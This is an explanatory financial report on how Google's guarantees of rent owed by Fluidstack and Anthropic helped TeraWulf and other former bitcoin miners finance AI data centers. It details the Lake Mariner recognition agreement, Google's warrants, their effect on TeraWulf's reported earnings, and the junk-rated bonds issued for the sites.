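# Google's credit guarantees for TeraWulf and other AI data-center developers, 2025–2026

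## Why data-center developers borrow on another company's credit

The developers are small companies that began as bitcoin miners and need billions of dollars to build data centers. Their tenants are young companies that develop AI models or rent out the computers that run them, and lenders may hesitate to rely on these tenants alone. Since August 2025, Google has repeatedly promised to meet certain of a tenant's obligations, chiefly rent, if the tenant does not, so lenders can also count on Google, within limits. The market and the press usually call this kind of guarantee a "backstop", and Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) describes it as new to AI financing.

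### The companies

TeraWulf is a developer, meaning it builds, owns and leases out data centers. Paul Prager and Nazar Khan, who had worked together at the energy company Beowulf Energy, founded it in February 2021 to run power-hungry computers that mine bitcoin. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange that December by merging with IKONICS, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). TeraWulf is still small relative to its plans. In 2025 it had a net loss of $661.4 million on revenue of $168.5 million, of which only $16.9 million came from its new business of leasing data centers, according to The Block's *TeraWulf posts higher revenue, wider loss in 2025*. By then it had signed leases worth more than $12.8 billion.

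Fluidstack is a neocloud, one of the younger companies that rent out AI computing capacity. It started in 2017 as an Oxford University spin-off, and its revenue grew from $1.8 million in 2022 to $66.2 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *FluidStack is in talks to raise $1B at an $18B valuation* (2026). In July 2026 it announced raising $830 million. Its valuation was $7.5 billion, less than half the $18 billion reportedly under discussion in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026).

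Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partnered with Fluidstack in November 2025 to build $50 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. In 2026 it also became a direct tenant of TeraWulf. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised about $81 billion.

Google, part of Alphabet, is a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies, like Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It also designs AI chips, which Anthropic is installing in data centers it is building with Fluidstack. Google therefore has a commercial interest in these data centers beyond whatever it earns from the guarantees.

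### From the AI company to the bondholders

In the 2025 arrangements, an AI company pays the neocloud for computing capacity, and the neocloud pays rent to a subsidiary of the developer. The developer's side uses that rent to pay interest and principal to its lenders, and whatever remains belongs to the developer's shareholders.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in upstate New York, the landlord is TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela Data, the tenant is Fluidstack and the guarantor is Google LLC, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025). Akela does not own the land. In the form of contract that TeraWulf filed with the 8-K, Fluidstack is a "sub-subtenant", and two other companies, Somerset and Brookings, are above Akela in the chain of leases. Another TeraWulf subsidiary, WULF Compute, sold $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025 to pay for the campus.

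A developer that leases to a neocloud such as Fluidstack can lose its rent in two ways. The AI company may stop paying Fluidstack, or Fluidstack may fail for its own reasons while its customer is still solvent. Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner covers the lease between Fluidstack and Akela, so it makes little difference to the landlord which of these happens. In Kentucky, Anthropic leased directly from TeraWulf's subsidiary Raylan Data, with no neocloud in between, so the rent depends on Anthropic alone. When TeraWulf (2026) announced the lease, its chief executive, Prager, presented the arrangement as part of a strategy of "maintaining direct relationships with our customers."

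All these subsidiaries exist because of project financing, in which a company that owns a single project borrows the money, repays it from that project's income and pledges that project's assets as security. When TeraWulf arranged a bridge loan (short-term borrowing until long-term debt can replace it) in March 2026, the borrower was Raylan Data, not the parent (TeraWulf, 2026). Ordinarily, if such a project fails, its lenders can seize the project but not the parent's other campuses, unless the parent has made a separate promise. A bad year in bitcoin mining at TeraWulf does not by itself reduce the rent available to repay Raylan Data's lenders, but those lenders have very little to rely on apart from that rent.

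### Why lenders look to the tenant

A bank that lends against an occupied office building can study its past rent. A new data center has no rent history and may still be unfinished when the developer borrows. Rent starts on the commencement date, when the developer hands over the finished building under the lease, so lenders have money at stake for many months before anyone owes rent. TeraWulf planned to deliver the first Lake Mariner buildings to Fluidstack in two phases during 2026, with ten years of rent starting at completion. In Kentucky, it was preparing to sell the bonds in December 2026 but expects the first capacity in the second half of 2027.

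The rent a data center will earn depends mainly on its critical IT load, which is the power in megawatts (MW) available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Some announcements give a larger capacity figure instead, which makes them hard to compare. TeraWulf's results for the third quarter of 2025 described its joint venture with Fluidstack at Abernathy, Texas, as 240 MW of capacity, but the company elsewhere gave the campus's critical IT load as 168 MW. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack leased about 360 MW of critical IT load for $6.7 billion over ten years, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley. That is roughly $1.9 million per megawatt per year. Anthropic's Kentucky lease, at about $19 billion over 20 years for 401 MW, comes to about $2.4 million per megawatt per year.

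So a lender in effect has a claim on ten or twenty years of payments from one tenant, and the claim's value depends on that tenant's ability to keep paying. Rating agencies grade this ability with letters. Standard & Poor's and Fitch use AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC, in descending order; Moody's equivalents are Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B and Caa. Plus and minus signs, or the numbers 1 to 3 at Moody's, mark steps within a letter grade. Debt rated BBB-/Baa3 or above is investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk debt they hold, and borrowers with junk ratings pay higher interest rates.

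A young tenant like Fluidstack is hard to place on that scale. Its Lake Mariner leases commit it to an average of $670 million a year, ten times its 2024 revenue. A lender could expect Fluidstack to pay that rent only if it trusted the company to grow, or trusted customers whose contracts the lender may never see. Anthropic is far larger and has just raised an enormous sum, but it also lacks an investment-grade rating, and the investment firm Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get one immediately after its listing, as Faisal reports.

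Long leases make the difficulty worse. Developers need them because a few years of rent would not repay the cost of construction, but each added year is another in which the tenant might fail or want to leave. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026), the Kentucky lease is based on the assumption that Anthropic "will be around and much larger in 20 years", and that is a long term given how fast AI is developing. If the tenant does fail or leave, the developer must find a new one for a very specialized building, possibly when other AI companies are also cutting back.

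A guarantee of the rent from an investment-grade company eases much of this worry. Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's finance chief, said of the Kentucky guarantee that such support improves financing terms and helps the company obtain more competitive long-term debt, according to 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026). The debt remains the developer's own, however. In September 2025, rating agencies were considering junk ratings for the Lake Mariner financing, from BB down to CCC, according to Bloomberg's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025). Moody's settled on Ba2 and Fitch on BB, both near the top of the junk range.

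### A guarantee compared with a loan, a shareholding and a lease

News reports have described Google as backing, funding and investing in these projects, sometimes all at once. The legal positions differ a good deal.

Google pays nothing under a guarantee as long as the tenant pays. If the tenant defaults or becomes insolvent, Google has to act, which at Lake Mariner means either paying a fee to end the lease or taking over as tenant. Its obligation there is capped at $3.2 billion, a little under half of the $6.7 billion in rent. TeraWulf's first, smaller guarantee of $1.8 billion amounted to about six years of protection, according to the summary in *TeraWulf, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call*. It would cover closer to five years of rent on the leases concerned, which averages about $370 million a year.

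If Google lent money for the building, it would be a creditor and would expect repayment even if the tenant never missed a rent payment. With a guarantee, the developer still has to raise all of the construction money elsewhere. For Kentucky, TeraWulf intends to sell about $5 billion of bonds and add about $1 billion of its own money. The $19 billion in headlines about the project is the rent Anthropic is to pay over two decades, and, as 金融界 pointed out, TeraWulf has not raised an equal amount of financing. Shareholders seem to have noticed the gap. TeraWulf's stock fell the day the Kentucky guarantee became public, and *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) describes investors' nervousness about who pays before the first tenant starts up.

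Equity is easier to confuse with the guarantee because the Lake Mariner deal included both. Blockworks' *Google involved in BTC miner TeraWulf's 'standout' hosting deal* reported in August 2025 that Google was taking a stake of roughly 8% in TeraWulf. The stake took the form of penny warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a nominal price, in this case 41,011,803 shares at one cent each. Exercising all of them would cost Google about $410,000, far too little to fund construction. TeraWulf issued the warrants as payment for the guarantee. When Google extended its guarantee to a third building a few days later, its prospective holding rose to about 14%, according to TeraWulf (2025). A shareholder gains if the developer prospers and ranks behind every lender if it does not, whereas a guarantor owes money when the party it backs fails to pay. Google can also give a guarantee without taking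 equity, as in Kentucky, where it receives a fee and no shares.

The fourth possibility is that the hyperscaler signs the lease itself. Amazon did this at the Stingray site in West Texas, signing a 15-year lease with Cipher Digital, another bitcoin miner turned developer, according to *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon owes the rent from the beginning, whereas a guarantor pays only if someone else defaults. This is arguably better for the lender, but it is a heavier commitment for the hyperscaler, which must pay for the building whether or not it has a use for it. Yet Cipher's bonds for Stingray were high yield too. Even with Amazon as the tenant, a small developer may finish the building late or not at all.

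### Why bitcoin miners were early partners

Cryptocurrency miners moved into AI data centers mainly because they had access to electricity. Securing power is among the most challenging parts of an AI data-center project, according to SiliconANGLE, and miners already controlled sites with large grid connections because mining requires large amounts of cheap power. TeraWulf's founders had spent years in energy development before they started mining. The company has since expanded beyond mining sites for the same reason. Its Kentucky campus occupies 250 acres of a former aluminum smelter, and smelting also uses large amounts of electricity.

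Miners wanted steadier income. TeraWulf's mining revenue fell from $43.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $26.1 million in the fourth. A ten-year lease at a known rent looks attractive by comparison, but a company with such earnings is unlikely to be able to borrow billions cheaply on its own credit. In early November 2026, TeraWulf's market value was about $5.8 billion, not much more than the bonds it was about to sell for one campus.

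Miners had leased to neoclouds before Google became involved. In 2024 Core Scientific signed 12-year contracts to host 200 MW of computers for the neocloud CoreWeave, for about $290 million a year. Nishant Sharma, a consultant interviewed by Blockworks, saw TeraWulf's agreement as the same sort of commitment with a guarantor added, which he thought gave TeraWulf "more financial certainty and independence". Sharma also expected other companies to make similar deals, and one did within weeks. In September 2025 Cipher leased more than 160 MW at its Barber Lake site in Texas to Fluidstack for ten years, with Google again guaranteeing part of the rent, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025). At Abernathy the guarantee was part of the plan from the start. TeraWulf (2025) announced that the venture would be project-financed and said that Google's support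 would materially improve the credit quality of its debt. In July 2026 TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% share to a group led by the tenant, Fluidstack, so the tenant's side is also due to own the building.

### Google's guarantees by date

- August 13, 2025: Lake Mariner, New York. Google guarantees $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf for two buildings.
- August 18, 2025: Lake Mariner again. A third building brings the total to about $3.2 billion.
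- September 25, 2025: Barber Lake, Texas. Google guarantees $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to Cipher.
- October 28, 2025: Abernathy, Texas. Google guarantees about $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to its joint venture with TeraWulf.
- December 2025: River Bend, Louisiana. Google backs Fluidstack's 15-year, $7 billion lease from Hut 8, a third bitcoin miner.
- November 4, 2026: Hawesville, Kentucky. Google guarantees Anthropic's rent to TeraWulf, the first case on this list without Fluidstack.

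## Google's first guarantee for TeraWulf, at Lake Mariner in New York

Lake Mariner is on the site of a retired coal-fired power plant in Barker, New York, where TeraWulf has mined bitcoin since 2022. According to TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, two AI tenants have leased space there. Core42 leased 60 MW of critical IT load in December 2024, and Fluidstack leased much more in August 2025. Google's guarantee applies to Fluidstack's leases.

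### From two buildings to three

On August 13, 2025, Fluidstack leased two buildings, CB-3 and CB-4, for ten years each. Together they would have slightly more than 200 MW and bring in about $3.7 billion in rent. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. Fluidstack also secured 30 days of exclusivity on a third building, CB-5. TeraWulf disclosed that its subsidiary Akela Data had agreed to pay the property firm CBRE a further commission of about $20 million if Fluidstack leased more capacity by the end of March 2026.

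A few days later, on August 18, TeraWulf announced that Fluidstack had also leased CB-5, which was planned to have 160 MW of capacity. Google guaranteed another $1.4 billion and received another 32.5 million warrants. The expansion brought the total rent to $6.7 billion and Google's total guarantee to $3.2 billion.

Fluidstack can extend each lease twice, for five years each time. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's law firm, puts the total rent at $16 billion if Fluidstack extends every lease twice. Lenders cannot count on the extra rent because Fluidstack decides whether to extend.

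The 10-K lists 378 MW for the three buildings, up from about 360 MW in the original announcements. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) lists 168 MW each for CB-4 and CB-5, which leaves 42 MW for CB-3. The 450 MW in TeraWulf's third-quarter 2025 results appears to be gross capacity, which includes power for cooling.

Most of the rent should be available to pay lenders. The tenant pays for all the electricity, and TeraWulf expected to keep about 85% of the rent from the first two buildings, or about $315 million a year, after operating expenses, property taxes and insurance.

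### The recognition agreement

Google's promise is in a recognition agreement, a contract among Akela as landlord, Fluidstack as tenant and Google. CB-3 and CB-4 each have one, and TeraWulf filed the form of these agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025. The CB-5 lease followed a few days later. TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces Fluidstack expansion with 160 MW CB-5 lease* reports that this lease has the same economic terms as the first two, so Google's guarantee for CB-5 probably works in much the same way.

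Landlords usually sign recognition agreements to assure a third party that they will respect its interest in a lease. The introductory clauses of the Lake Mariner agreement fit this pattern, describing Google's wish for an option to take over Fluidstack's lease with as little disruption as possible. Later clauses set out Google's duties toward the landlord, Akela, so the contract is partly a guarantee for Akela and partly an option for Google on a data center.

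The $1.8 billion figure comes from TeraWulf's announcements and does not appear in the form. In the contract, the amount depends on a schedule of termination fees (Exhibit C) and on Google's right to leave the lease early (Exhibit D). TeraWulf published only the title pages of both exhibits, as SEC rules allow, so outsiders can follow the procedure in detail but cannot tell how much Google would owe in a given year.

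### When Fluidstack misses a payment

If Fluidstack breaches the lease, Akela must notify Google in writing before it can end the lease, and Google may fix the breach on Fluidstack's behalf. If the breach is unpaid rent, Google has 15 days from receiving the notice to say that it will pay. It must then pay within 30 days of receiving a correct, itemized invoice. Akela must accept the money as if Fluidstack had paid it, and no default occurs.

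Google has no duty to step in at this stage, but doing so could be a cheap way to deal with a temporary problem. Rent on the three buildings averages about $56 million a month, and Google could cover one month without changing the lease.

Google has to act only after Fluidstack's failure to pay has become a formal default under the lease or Fluidstack has become insolvent. Akela must notify Google immediately, and Google then has 30 days to verify what has happened. Akela and Fluidstack must cooperate with Google's reasonable requests for documents.

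Within those 30 days, the contract requires Google to take over the lease and pay the overdue rent, with two exceptions. Google may pay the termination fee instead if the default or insolvency occurs after the first six years of the lease, or if the computers in the building could use less than half of its "baseline capacity". These terms are stricter than TeraWulf's summary in the 8-K, which presents the two options as open alternatives.

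This restriction probably explains the six years of protection mentioned on TeraWulf's August 2025 earnings call, since for six years Google generally cannot pay a fee to get out of the guarantee.

The restriction also matters a great deal to the first lenders, because the $3.2 billion of bonds that paid for the campus mature in 2030, while it is still in force. CB-3's lease began in July 2026, so its six years will end in July 2032, and the other buildings' will end later. If Fluidstack fails while the bonds are outstanding and at least half of the baseline capacity is in place, Google has to become the tenant. Any lender that refinances the bonds for a longer term will have to consider the later years, when Google can choose whichever option costs it less.

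The test of half the capacity is harder to assess. The published form leaves the number of megawatts blank and defines baseline capacity only for the first five years of the lease, so it is unclear how the test applies in the sixth year. The test seems meant to spare Google from taking on ten years of rent for a nearly empty building if few computers have arrived. But Fluidstack and its customers, not Akela or its lenders, decide how quickly to install the computers. Until the building is half equipped, Akela and its lenders may receive a single payment instead of the new tenant they had hoped for.

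If Google makes no choice within the 30 days, the contract treats it as having chosen the fee, if that option is available. Otherwise, Google becomes the tenant.

| What has happened | What Google may do | If Google does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent in the first six years, building at least half equipped | Take over the lease, or keep paying the rent and postpone the decision | It takes over the lease |
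| Insolvency in the first six years, building at least half equipped | Take over the lease | It takes over the lease |
| Unpaid rent after year six, or with the building less than half equipped | Pay the fee, take over the lease, or keep paying the rent and postpone the decision | It owes the fee |
| Insolvency after year six, or with the building less than half equipped | Pay the fee or take over the lease | It owes the fee |
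| Another kind of breach | Take over the lease if it wishes | It owes nothing under the guarantee |

### Postponing the decision

The right to postpone exists only while Fluidstack is behind on its rent but not insolvent. Google pays everything Fluidstack owes and continues to pay any rent Fluidstack misses. Akela can use this money like ordinary rent, and Google cannot deduct its own claims from it. In return, Akela must make commercially reasonable efforts to recover the debt from Fluidstack, by suing if necessary, and pass on whatever it recovers to Google.

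Lenders should notice little difference in the meantime because rent payments continue. Google gains time to see whether Fluidstack can recover. If Fluidstack repays everything and remains solvent, the default is cured and the guarantee continues as before.

The contract sets no maximum length for this arrangement, which ends when Google decides to end it, when Google misses a payment or when Fluidstack becomes insolvent. The 30-day period then resumes where it stopped, and Google must make its choice.

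Google probably could not gain the option to pay the fee just by continuing to pay from year five until after year six, because under the contract the option depends on when the default occurred, not on when Google decides. If Fluidstack became insolvent in year seven, however, Google might argue that the insolvency was a new event that allowed it to pay the fee. The wording does not clearly rule this out.

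### If Google pays the fee

Choosing the fee ends the lease immediately. Akela has up to 45 days after the verification period to invoice Google, and Google has 15 days to pay. Up to about 90 days could pass between the default notice and the payment. Rent on the three buildings averages about $165 million over that time, so the developer would need some cash reserves to keep paying its lenders.

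Akela sets the fee, up to the maximum in the unpublished schedule for that date. Google must pay it into an account named in the Google Financial Support Agreement, a separate contract among Google, Akela and the lenders. Because this is not Akela's ordinary bank account, Akela cannot spend the money on something else before the lenders can claim it.

Once Google has paid the fee, Akela gives up all its claims against Fluidstack under the lease, including rent for the remaining years. Google has no further obligations under the lease, and it receives shares in Akela, the company that owns the buildings. Google's stake is the fee divided by the total cost of developing the project, including land development, construction, equipment and financing.

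Akela therefore has a reason to ask for less than the maximum, since a smaller fee would leave TeraWulf with more of the company. Akela's lenders would presumably object, because they rank ahead of shareholders and would rather have the larger payment, regardless of who owns the shares afterward.

### If Google takes over the lease

Google becomes the tenant through a novation agreement, which replaces one party to a contract with another. The three companies have 15 days to sign it after Google announces its choice. If they don't, the contract treats them as having signed, and Google owes the rent either way. Google must also pay Fluidstack's overdue rent within 15 days of receiving a correct invoice, but it is not liable for Fluidstack's other earlier breaches.

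This is probably the best outcome for Akela and its lenders, because the lease continues with a much stronger tenant. It's unclear how long the lease would continue, since the novation agreement lets Google end it early on terms set out in the unpublished Exhibit D. That right may keep Google's total exposure near the announced $3.2 billion. The contract expressly limits Google's liability to the fee if Google chooses that option. If Google becomes the tenant instead, its liability depends on the lease and the novation agreement, so nobody outside the deal can confirm that $3.2 billion is the most it could pay.

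Google would at least have the use of the buildings. Fluidstack customers with contracts for 200 MW or more could stay for up to 12 months on commercially reasonable terms while they arranged to move. After that, Google could install its own computers or find other customers. The companies also planned for Google to keep its own equipment there while Fluidstack was the tenant. If the lease ends, Google has up to 120 days to remove that equipment, rent-free if it has chosen to pay the fee.

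On the same day, Akela signed two more recognition agreements with unnamed "providers" whose property was to be used in the buildings. These providers can also remedy Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over its leases, so they may compete with Google for the space.

### What could leave Akela without Google's support

The 10-K describes Google as supporting Fluidstack's "payment and performance obligations", but the form of contract is narrower. If Fluidstack is solvent and paying its rent but breaks another term of the lease, Akela must give Google 30 days' notice before ending the lease. Google may then take over, but if it declines, its guarantee ends with the lease. Akela can keep the guarantee by not ending the lease, so the narrower terms may matter little in practice as long as the rent is paid.

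Akela can also lose the guarantee if an assurance it gave Google proves false. It assured Google, among other things, that the lease was valid and that it owned the building free of claims other than those of its lenders. If a false assurance seriously harms Google and Akela does not correct the problem within 10 business days of notice, Google can cancel the agreement.

A third provision would affect lenders that seized the project and wanted to sell it. If Akela transfers the lease to a company that is not a "qualified data center operator", and the lease ends as part of that transfer, the guarantee ends too. Lenders would need a buyer that meets the definition, which is in the unpublished lease. Other terms favor lenders, including one that keeps Google bound if Akela and Fluidstack later amend the lease.

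### The guarantee compared with the cost of the buildings

In August 2025, TeraWulf expected to spend $8–10 million per megawatt of critical IT load. At that rate, 200 MW would cost $1.6–2.0 billion, and Google's first guarantee, for $1.8 billion, was in the middle of that range. The 378 MW that Fluidstack now leases would cost $3.0–3.8 billion, and the $3.2 billion guarantee equals 85–106% of that cost.

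Griffin reports that by November 2026, Fleury, TeraWulf's finance chief, had a better estimate of the cost, about $8.9 million per megawatt. At that rate, the three Fluidstack buildings would cost about $3.4 billion, and the guarantee would equal about 95% of that. So although Google has guaranteed less than half of the rent, the amount is close to what TeraWulf needs to build the campus. Lenders care more about the comparison with construction cost, because they have financed the construction and have no claim to the developer's future profit.

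If Fluidstack failed in year seven and Google chose to pay, four years of rent would remain, or about $2.7 billion at the average rate. The maximum fee for that year is not public, so this example assumes half of the full guarantee, or $1.6 billion. With a construction cost of $3.4 billion, Google would receive about 48% of Akela. Its share would be 53% if construction cost $8 million per megawatt and 42% if it cost $10 million. Financing costs also count toward the total, so the true percentages would be somewhat lower.

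Google would thus have paid $1.6 billion to avoid $2.7 billion of rent, and would own nearly half of a company whose buildings had no tenant. If the fee had repaid most of the debt and another tenant was available, Google might recover a good part of its money through that stake. It might recover very little in a year when many AI companies were failing, because there might be little demand for the space.

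This example treats the three buildings as one project, but the contract does not. Each recognition agreement would give Google a share in Akela based on one fee, although Akela is the landlord of all three buildings. The published form does not explain how to combine these shares and sets no upper limit on them. Google's support for CB-3 is $600 million, according to TeraWulf (2026), but 42 MW at $8.9 million per megawatt would cost only about $374 million. If Google paid a fee close to the full $600 million, the formula could produce a share of more than 100%. The parties would presumably have to negotiate, unless the unpublished schedule keeps the fee lower.

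The $600 million also suggests that Google has guaranteed more years of rent at CB-3 than at CB-4. If rent is proportional to capacity, CB-3 brings in about $74 million a year, and Google has guaranteed roughly eight years of it. If the remaining $1.2 billion of the original guarantee is for CB-4, it covers only about four years of that building's rent.

### What Google received for the guarantee

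Google's penny warrants cover 73.5 million TeraWulf shares, of which 41.0 million are for the first two buildings and 32.5 million for the third. Their exercise price is so low that each warrant is worth almost as much as a share.

TeraWulf did not separately report the warrants' value in August 2025, but its accounts for September allow an estimate. They include $573 million of "deferred charges", which are costs that the company will recognize later. Only $57 million of this was paid in cash. The other $515 million or so was probably the warrants, at an average of about $7 a share. The later values come from TeraWulf's balance sheets and its reported gains and losses on the warrants. For November 2026, the estimate is TeraWulf's market value of about $5.8 billion divided by the 499 million shares outstanding at the end of June.

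| Date | Value of Google's warrants | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about $515 million (estimate) | $7 |
| September 30, 2025 | $840 million | $11 |
| December 31, 2025 | $845 million | $11 |
| March 31, 2026 | about $1.06 billion | $14 |
| June 30, 2026 | $1.82 billion | $25 |
| September 30, 2026 | about $1.09 billion | $15 |
| Early November 2026 | about $855 million (estimate) | $12 |

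The last two rows assume that Google had not yet exercised any warrants.

At the August 2025 value, TeraWulf's shareholders gave up $515 million, about 16% of the guaranteed amount, or 1.6% a year over ten years. To save that much in interest, the guarantee would have to lower the rate on $3.2 billion of five-year bonds by about 3.2 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but the comparison may be too harsh, because TeraWulf might not have been able to borrow that much at any reasonable rate without Google. The 10-K calls Google's support "a key factor" in the financing.

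The value of the warrants Google received for its guarantee has since moved with TeraWulf's stock, in a way neither company could have predicted. At the end of June 2026, the warrants were worth more than half the total Google had guaranteed at Lake Mariner. With a fixed cash fee, as in Kentucky, TeraWulf's shareholders would have kept that gain, but the company would have had to pay the fee when it had little cash to spare.

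Google also has some protection against dilution, which is the shrinking of an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. TeraWulf has borrowed through convertible notes, which holders can exchange for stock. Under the form of warrant filed for CB-3 and CB-4, the number of shares Google can acquire is multiplied by (439,517,040 + *n*) / 439,517,040, where *n* is the number of shares issued to holders of certain convertible notes. If those holders received 44 million shares, Google's warrants would cover about 10% more shares. Ordinary sales of new stock do not trigger this adjustment. TeraWulf raised about $1.2 billion from such sales in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, exercising the warrants in full would have given Google just under 13% of the company, down from the 14% announced in August 2025.

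### The pledge of the warrants

TeraWulf issued the warrants when it signed the agreements, but Google's guarantee of each lease begins only on that lease's commencement date. Because Google received this payment before its guarantees began, it agreed to pledge the warrants to the lenders financing construction. The pledge lasts until the commencement date or until the borrower has repaid the loan.

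TeraWulf's presentation to investors described the stake as "Structured for Benefit of Lenders During Construction". That benefit is limited because lenders would most want to use the pledge if construction had gone badly wrong, and TeraWulf's stock would probably have fallen heavily by then. The warrants were worth $1.8 billion in June 2026 because investors expected the buildings to be finished.

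Google normally has to wait until the commencement date to exercise the warrants for a building. After an "outside completion date" set in the contract, it can exercise them even if the building is unfinished, subject to the lenders' pledge. All the warrants expire on August 13, 2030, and any that Google has not exercised by then convert into shares automatically if they still have value.

### The effect on TeraWulf's reported profit

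TeraWulf carries the warrants on its balance sheet as a liability at their current value. It reports a loss when its share price rises, because the liability grows, and a gain when the price falls. These gains and losses involve no cash, but they are large enough to hide the results of the business itself.

Changes in the value of warrants and derivatives accounted for $429.8 million, or about two-thirds, of TeraWulf's 2025 net loss, according to Blockspace's *TeraWulf 2025 earnings* (2026). They added another $216.3 million in losses in the first quarter of 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026). In the second quarter, TeraWulf lost nearly $940 million, of which $755.7 million came from the warrants, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*.

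The effect reversed when TeraWulf's stock fell in the third quarter of 2026. The company reported net income of about $710 million on revenue of $76 million. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) puts the gain on the warrants at about $728 million, so without it TeraWulf would have lost about $18 million.

This also explains an apparent contradiction in the press. Bannon (2026), in *TeraWulf (NASDAQ:WULF) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.15 EPS*, gives a loss of three cents per share for the same quarter. Removing the warrant gain and counting Google's 73.5 million shares as if it already owned them gives roughly that figure. Lease revenue, which almost doubled from the previous quarter to $63 million, is a better guide than either earnings figure to whether TeraWulf can support its debts.

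### Which buildings are finished

By early November 2026, TeraWulf had delivered only CB-3, the smallest of Fluidstack's three buildings. In its first-quarter results, TeraWulf (2026) had expected to deliver it in May, but the lease did not begin until July 13. When the lease began, $600 million of Google's guarantee, about 19% of the total, took effect.

Fluidstack's equipment was running in two of CB-4's four data halls, and TeraWulf expected the first rent shortly and the other two halls by the end of the year. Rent may start before Google's guarantee does, because TeraWulf linked the start of the CB-3 guarantee to delivery of the whole building. At the end of June, Lake Mariner had 81 MW earning revenue, 21 MW more than Core42 leases, so about half of CB-3 seems to have been earning revenue before its guarantee began. If CB-4 follows the same pattern, Google's guarantee for it will begin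 only when all four halls are ready.

CB-5 is further behind schedule. TeraWulf first planned to open it in the second half of 2026 and now expects to finish it by the end of March 2027. If it does, Google's full $3.2 billion guarantee will be in force about 19 months after Google agreed to it.

TeraWulf has been spending borrowed money on construction. Griffin reports that by the end of September 2026, about $2.9 billion had been spent on the Lake Mariner project, including Core42's buildings, and about $1 billion remained to be spent. If Fluidstack had failed that autumn, Google would have had to act on its guarantee only for CB-3. For the two larger buildings, lenders would have had the unfinished property and the pledged warrants, but no guaranteed rent.

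## The bonds sold on Google's guarantees at Lake Mariner and Abernathy

In October 2025, TeraWulf's subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of secured notes at a fixed interest rate of 7.75%. The investors who bought them are the lenders exposed to Lake Mariner's unfinished buildings. Two months after that sale, a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack sold about $1.3 billion of similar notes for Abernathy, Texas. Both issues were junk bonds, even though Google, which is rated far above investment grade, had guaranteed rent at both sites.

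### Demand for the Lake Mariner notes

Investors ordered more than $10 billion of the notes, according to Bloomberg, or over three times the amount on offer. They did so even though tariffs and the collapse of First Brands, an auto-parts supplier, were pushing up companies' borrowing costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *TeraWulf Seeks $3.2 Billion of Junk Bonds for NY Data Center* (2025), and TeraWulf had never sold a junk bond before. Investors often order more of a popular bond than they want because they expect to receive only part of it, so real demand was probably lower, but it was still comfortably more than TeraWulf needed.

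Cahill (2025), the law firm for the initial purchasers, noted that the structure had been called the first of its kind. It also described the notes themselves as backstopped by Alphabet, which is misleading. According to TeraWulf (2025), three of WULF Compute's own subsidiaries, including Akela, guarantee repayment of the notes. Google guarantees only Fluidstack's leases, so it would owe the bondholders nothing if WULF Compute ran out of money because a building was late.

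### What the bondholders can claim

The bondholders have the first claim on nearly all the assets of WULF Compute and those three subsidiaries. They also have a claim on the shares of WULF Compute, so after a default they could take over the whole company instead of seizing its buildings one at a time. Their security also includes a "lockbox", a bank account that belongs to Fluidstack but from which it cannot freely withdraw money. Because the account belongs to the tenant, it may let the bondholders intercept money from Fluidstack's customers before Fluidstack can spend it.

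TeraWulf's annual report, reproduced by edgar.tools, describes another protection. A Google affiliate promised the collateral agent, which holds the security for all the lenders, that it would pay the termination fee or have Google pay it. Lenders therefore have their own right to the fee and need not rely on Akela to pursue it. The report calls this promise unconditional, but payment follows the timetable in the recognition agreements. Presumably no fee is due under the promise for a building whose guarantee has not begun.

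During construction, the bondholders depend more on TeraWulf, which promised to give WULF Compute whatever money it needed to finish the buildings on time. TeraWulf would therefore cover any cost overruns, at least while it could raise money, which is an exception to the usual separation between a project and its parent. Selling stock could become much harder if trouble at Lake Mariner pushed down TeraWulf's share price.

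### The cost of the debt

At 7.75%, interest on $3.2 billion is $248 million a year, due in April and October. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) compared that with TeraWulf's 2024 revenue of only about $140 million. Once all three buildings are open, Fluidstack's rent will average about $670 million a year. If TeraWulf keeps 85% of that after operating costs, as it expected to do at the first two buildings, it will have about $570 million, or 2.3 times the interest.

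Each percentage point of interest costs WULF Compute $32 million a year, or $160 million over five years if it repays none of the principal early. The company also paid $105.4 million in fees and other costs to issue the notes. With those costs included, the effective interest rate is 8.7%, according to the company's annual report.

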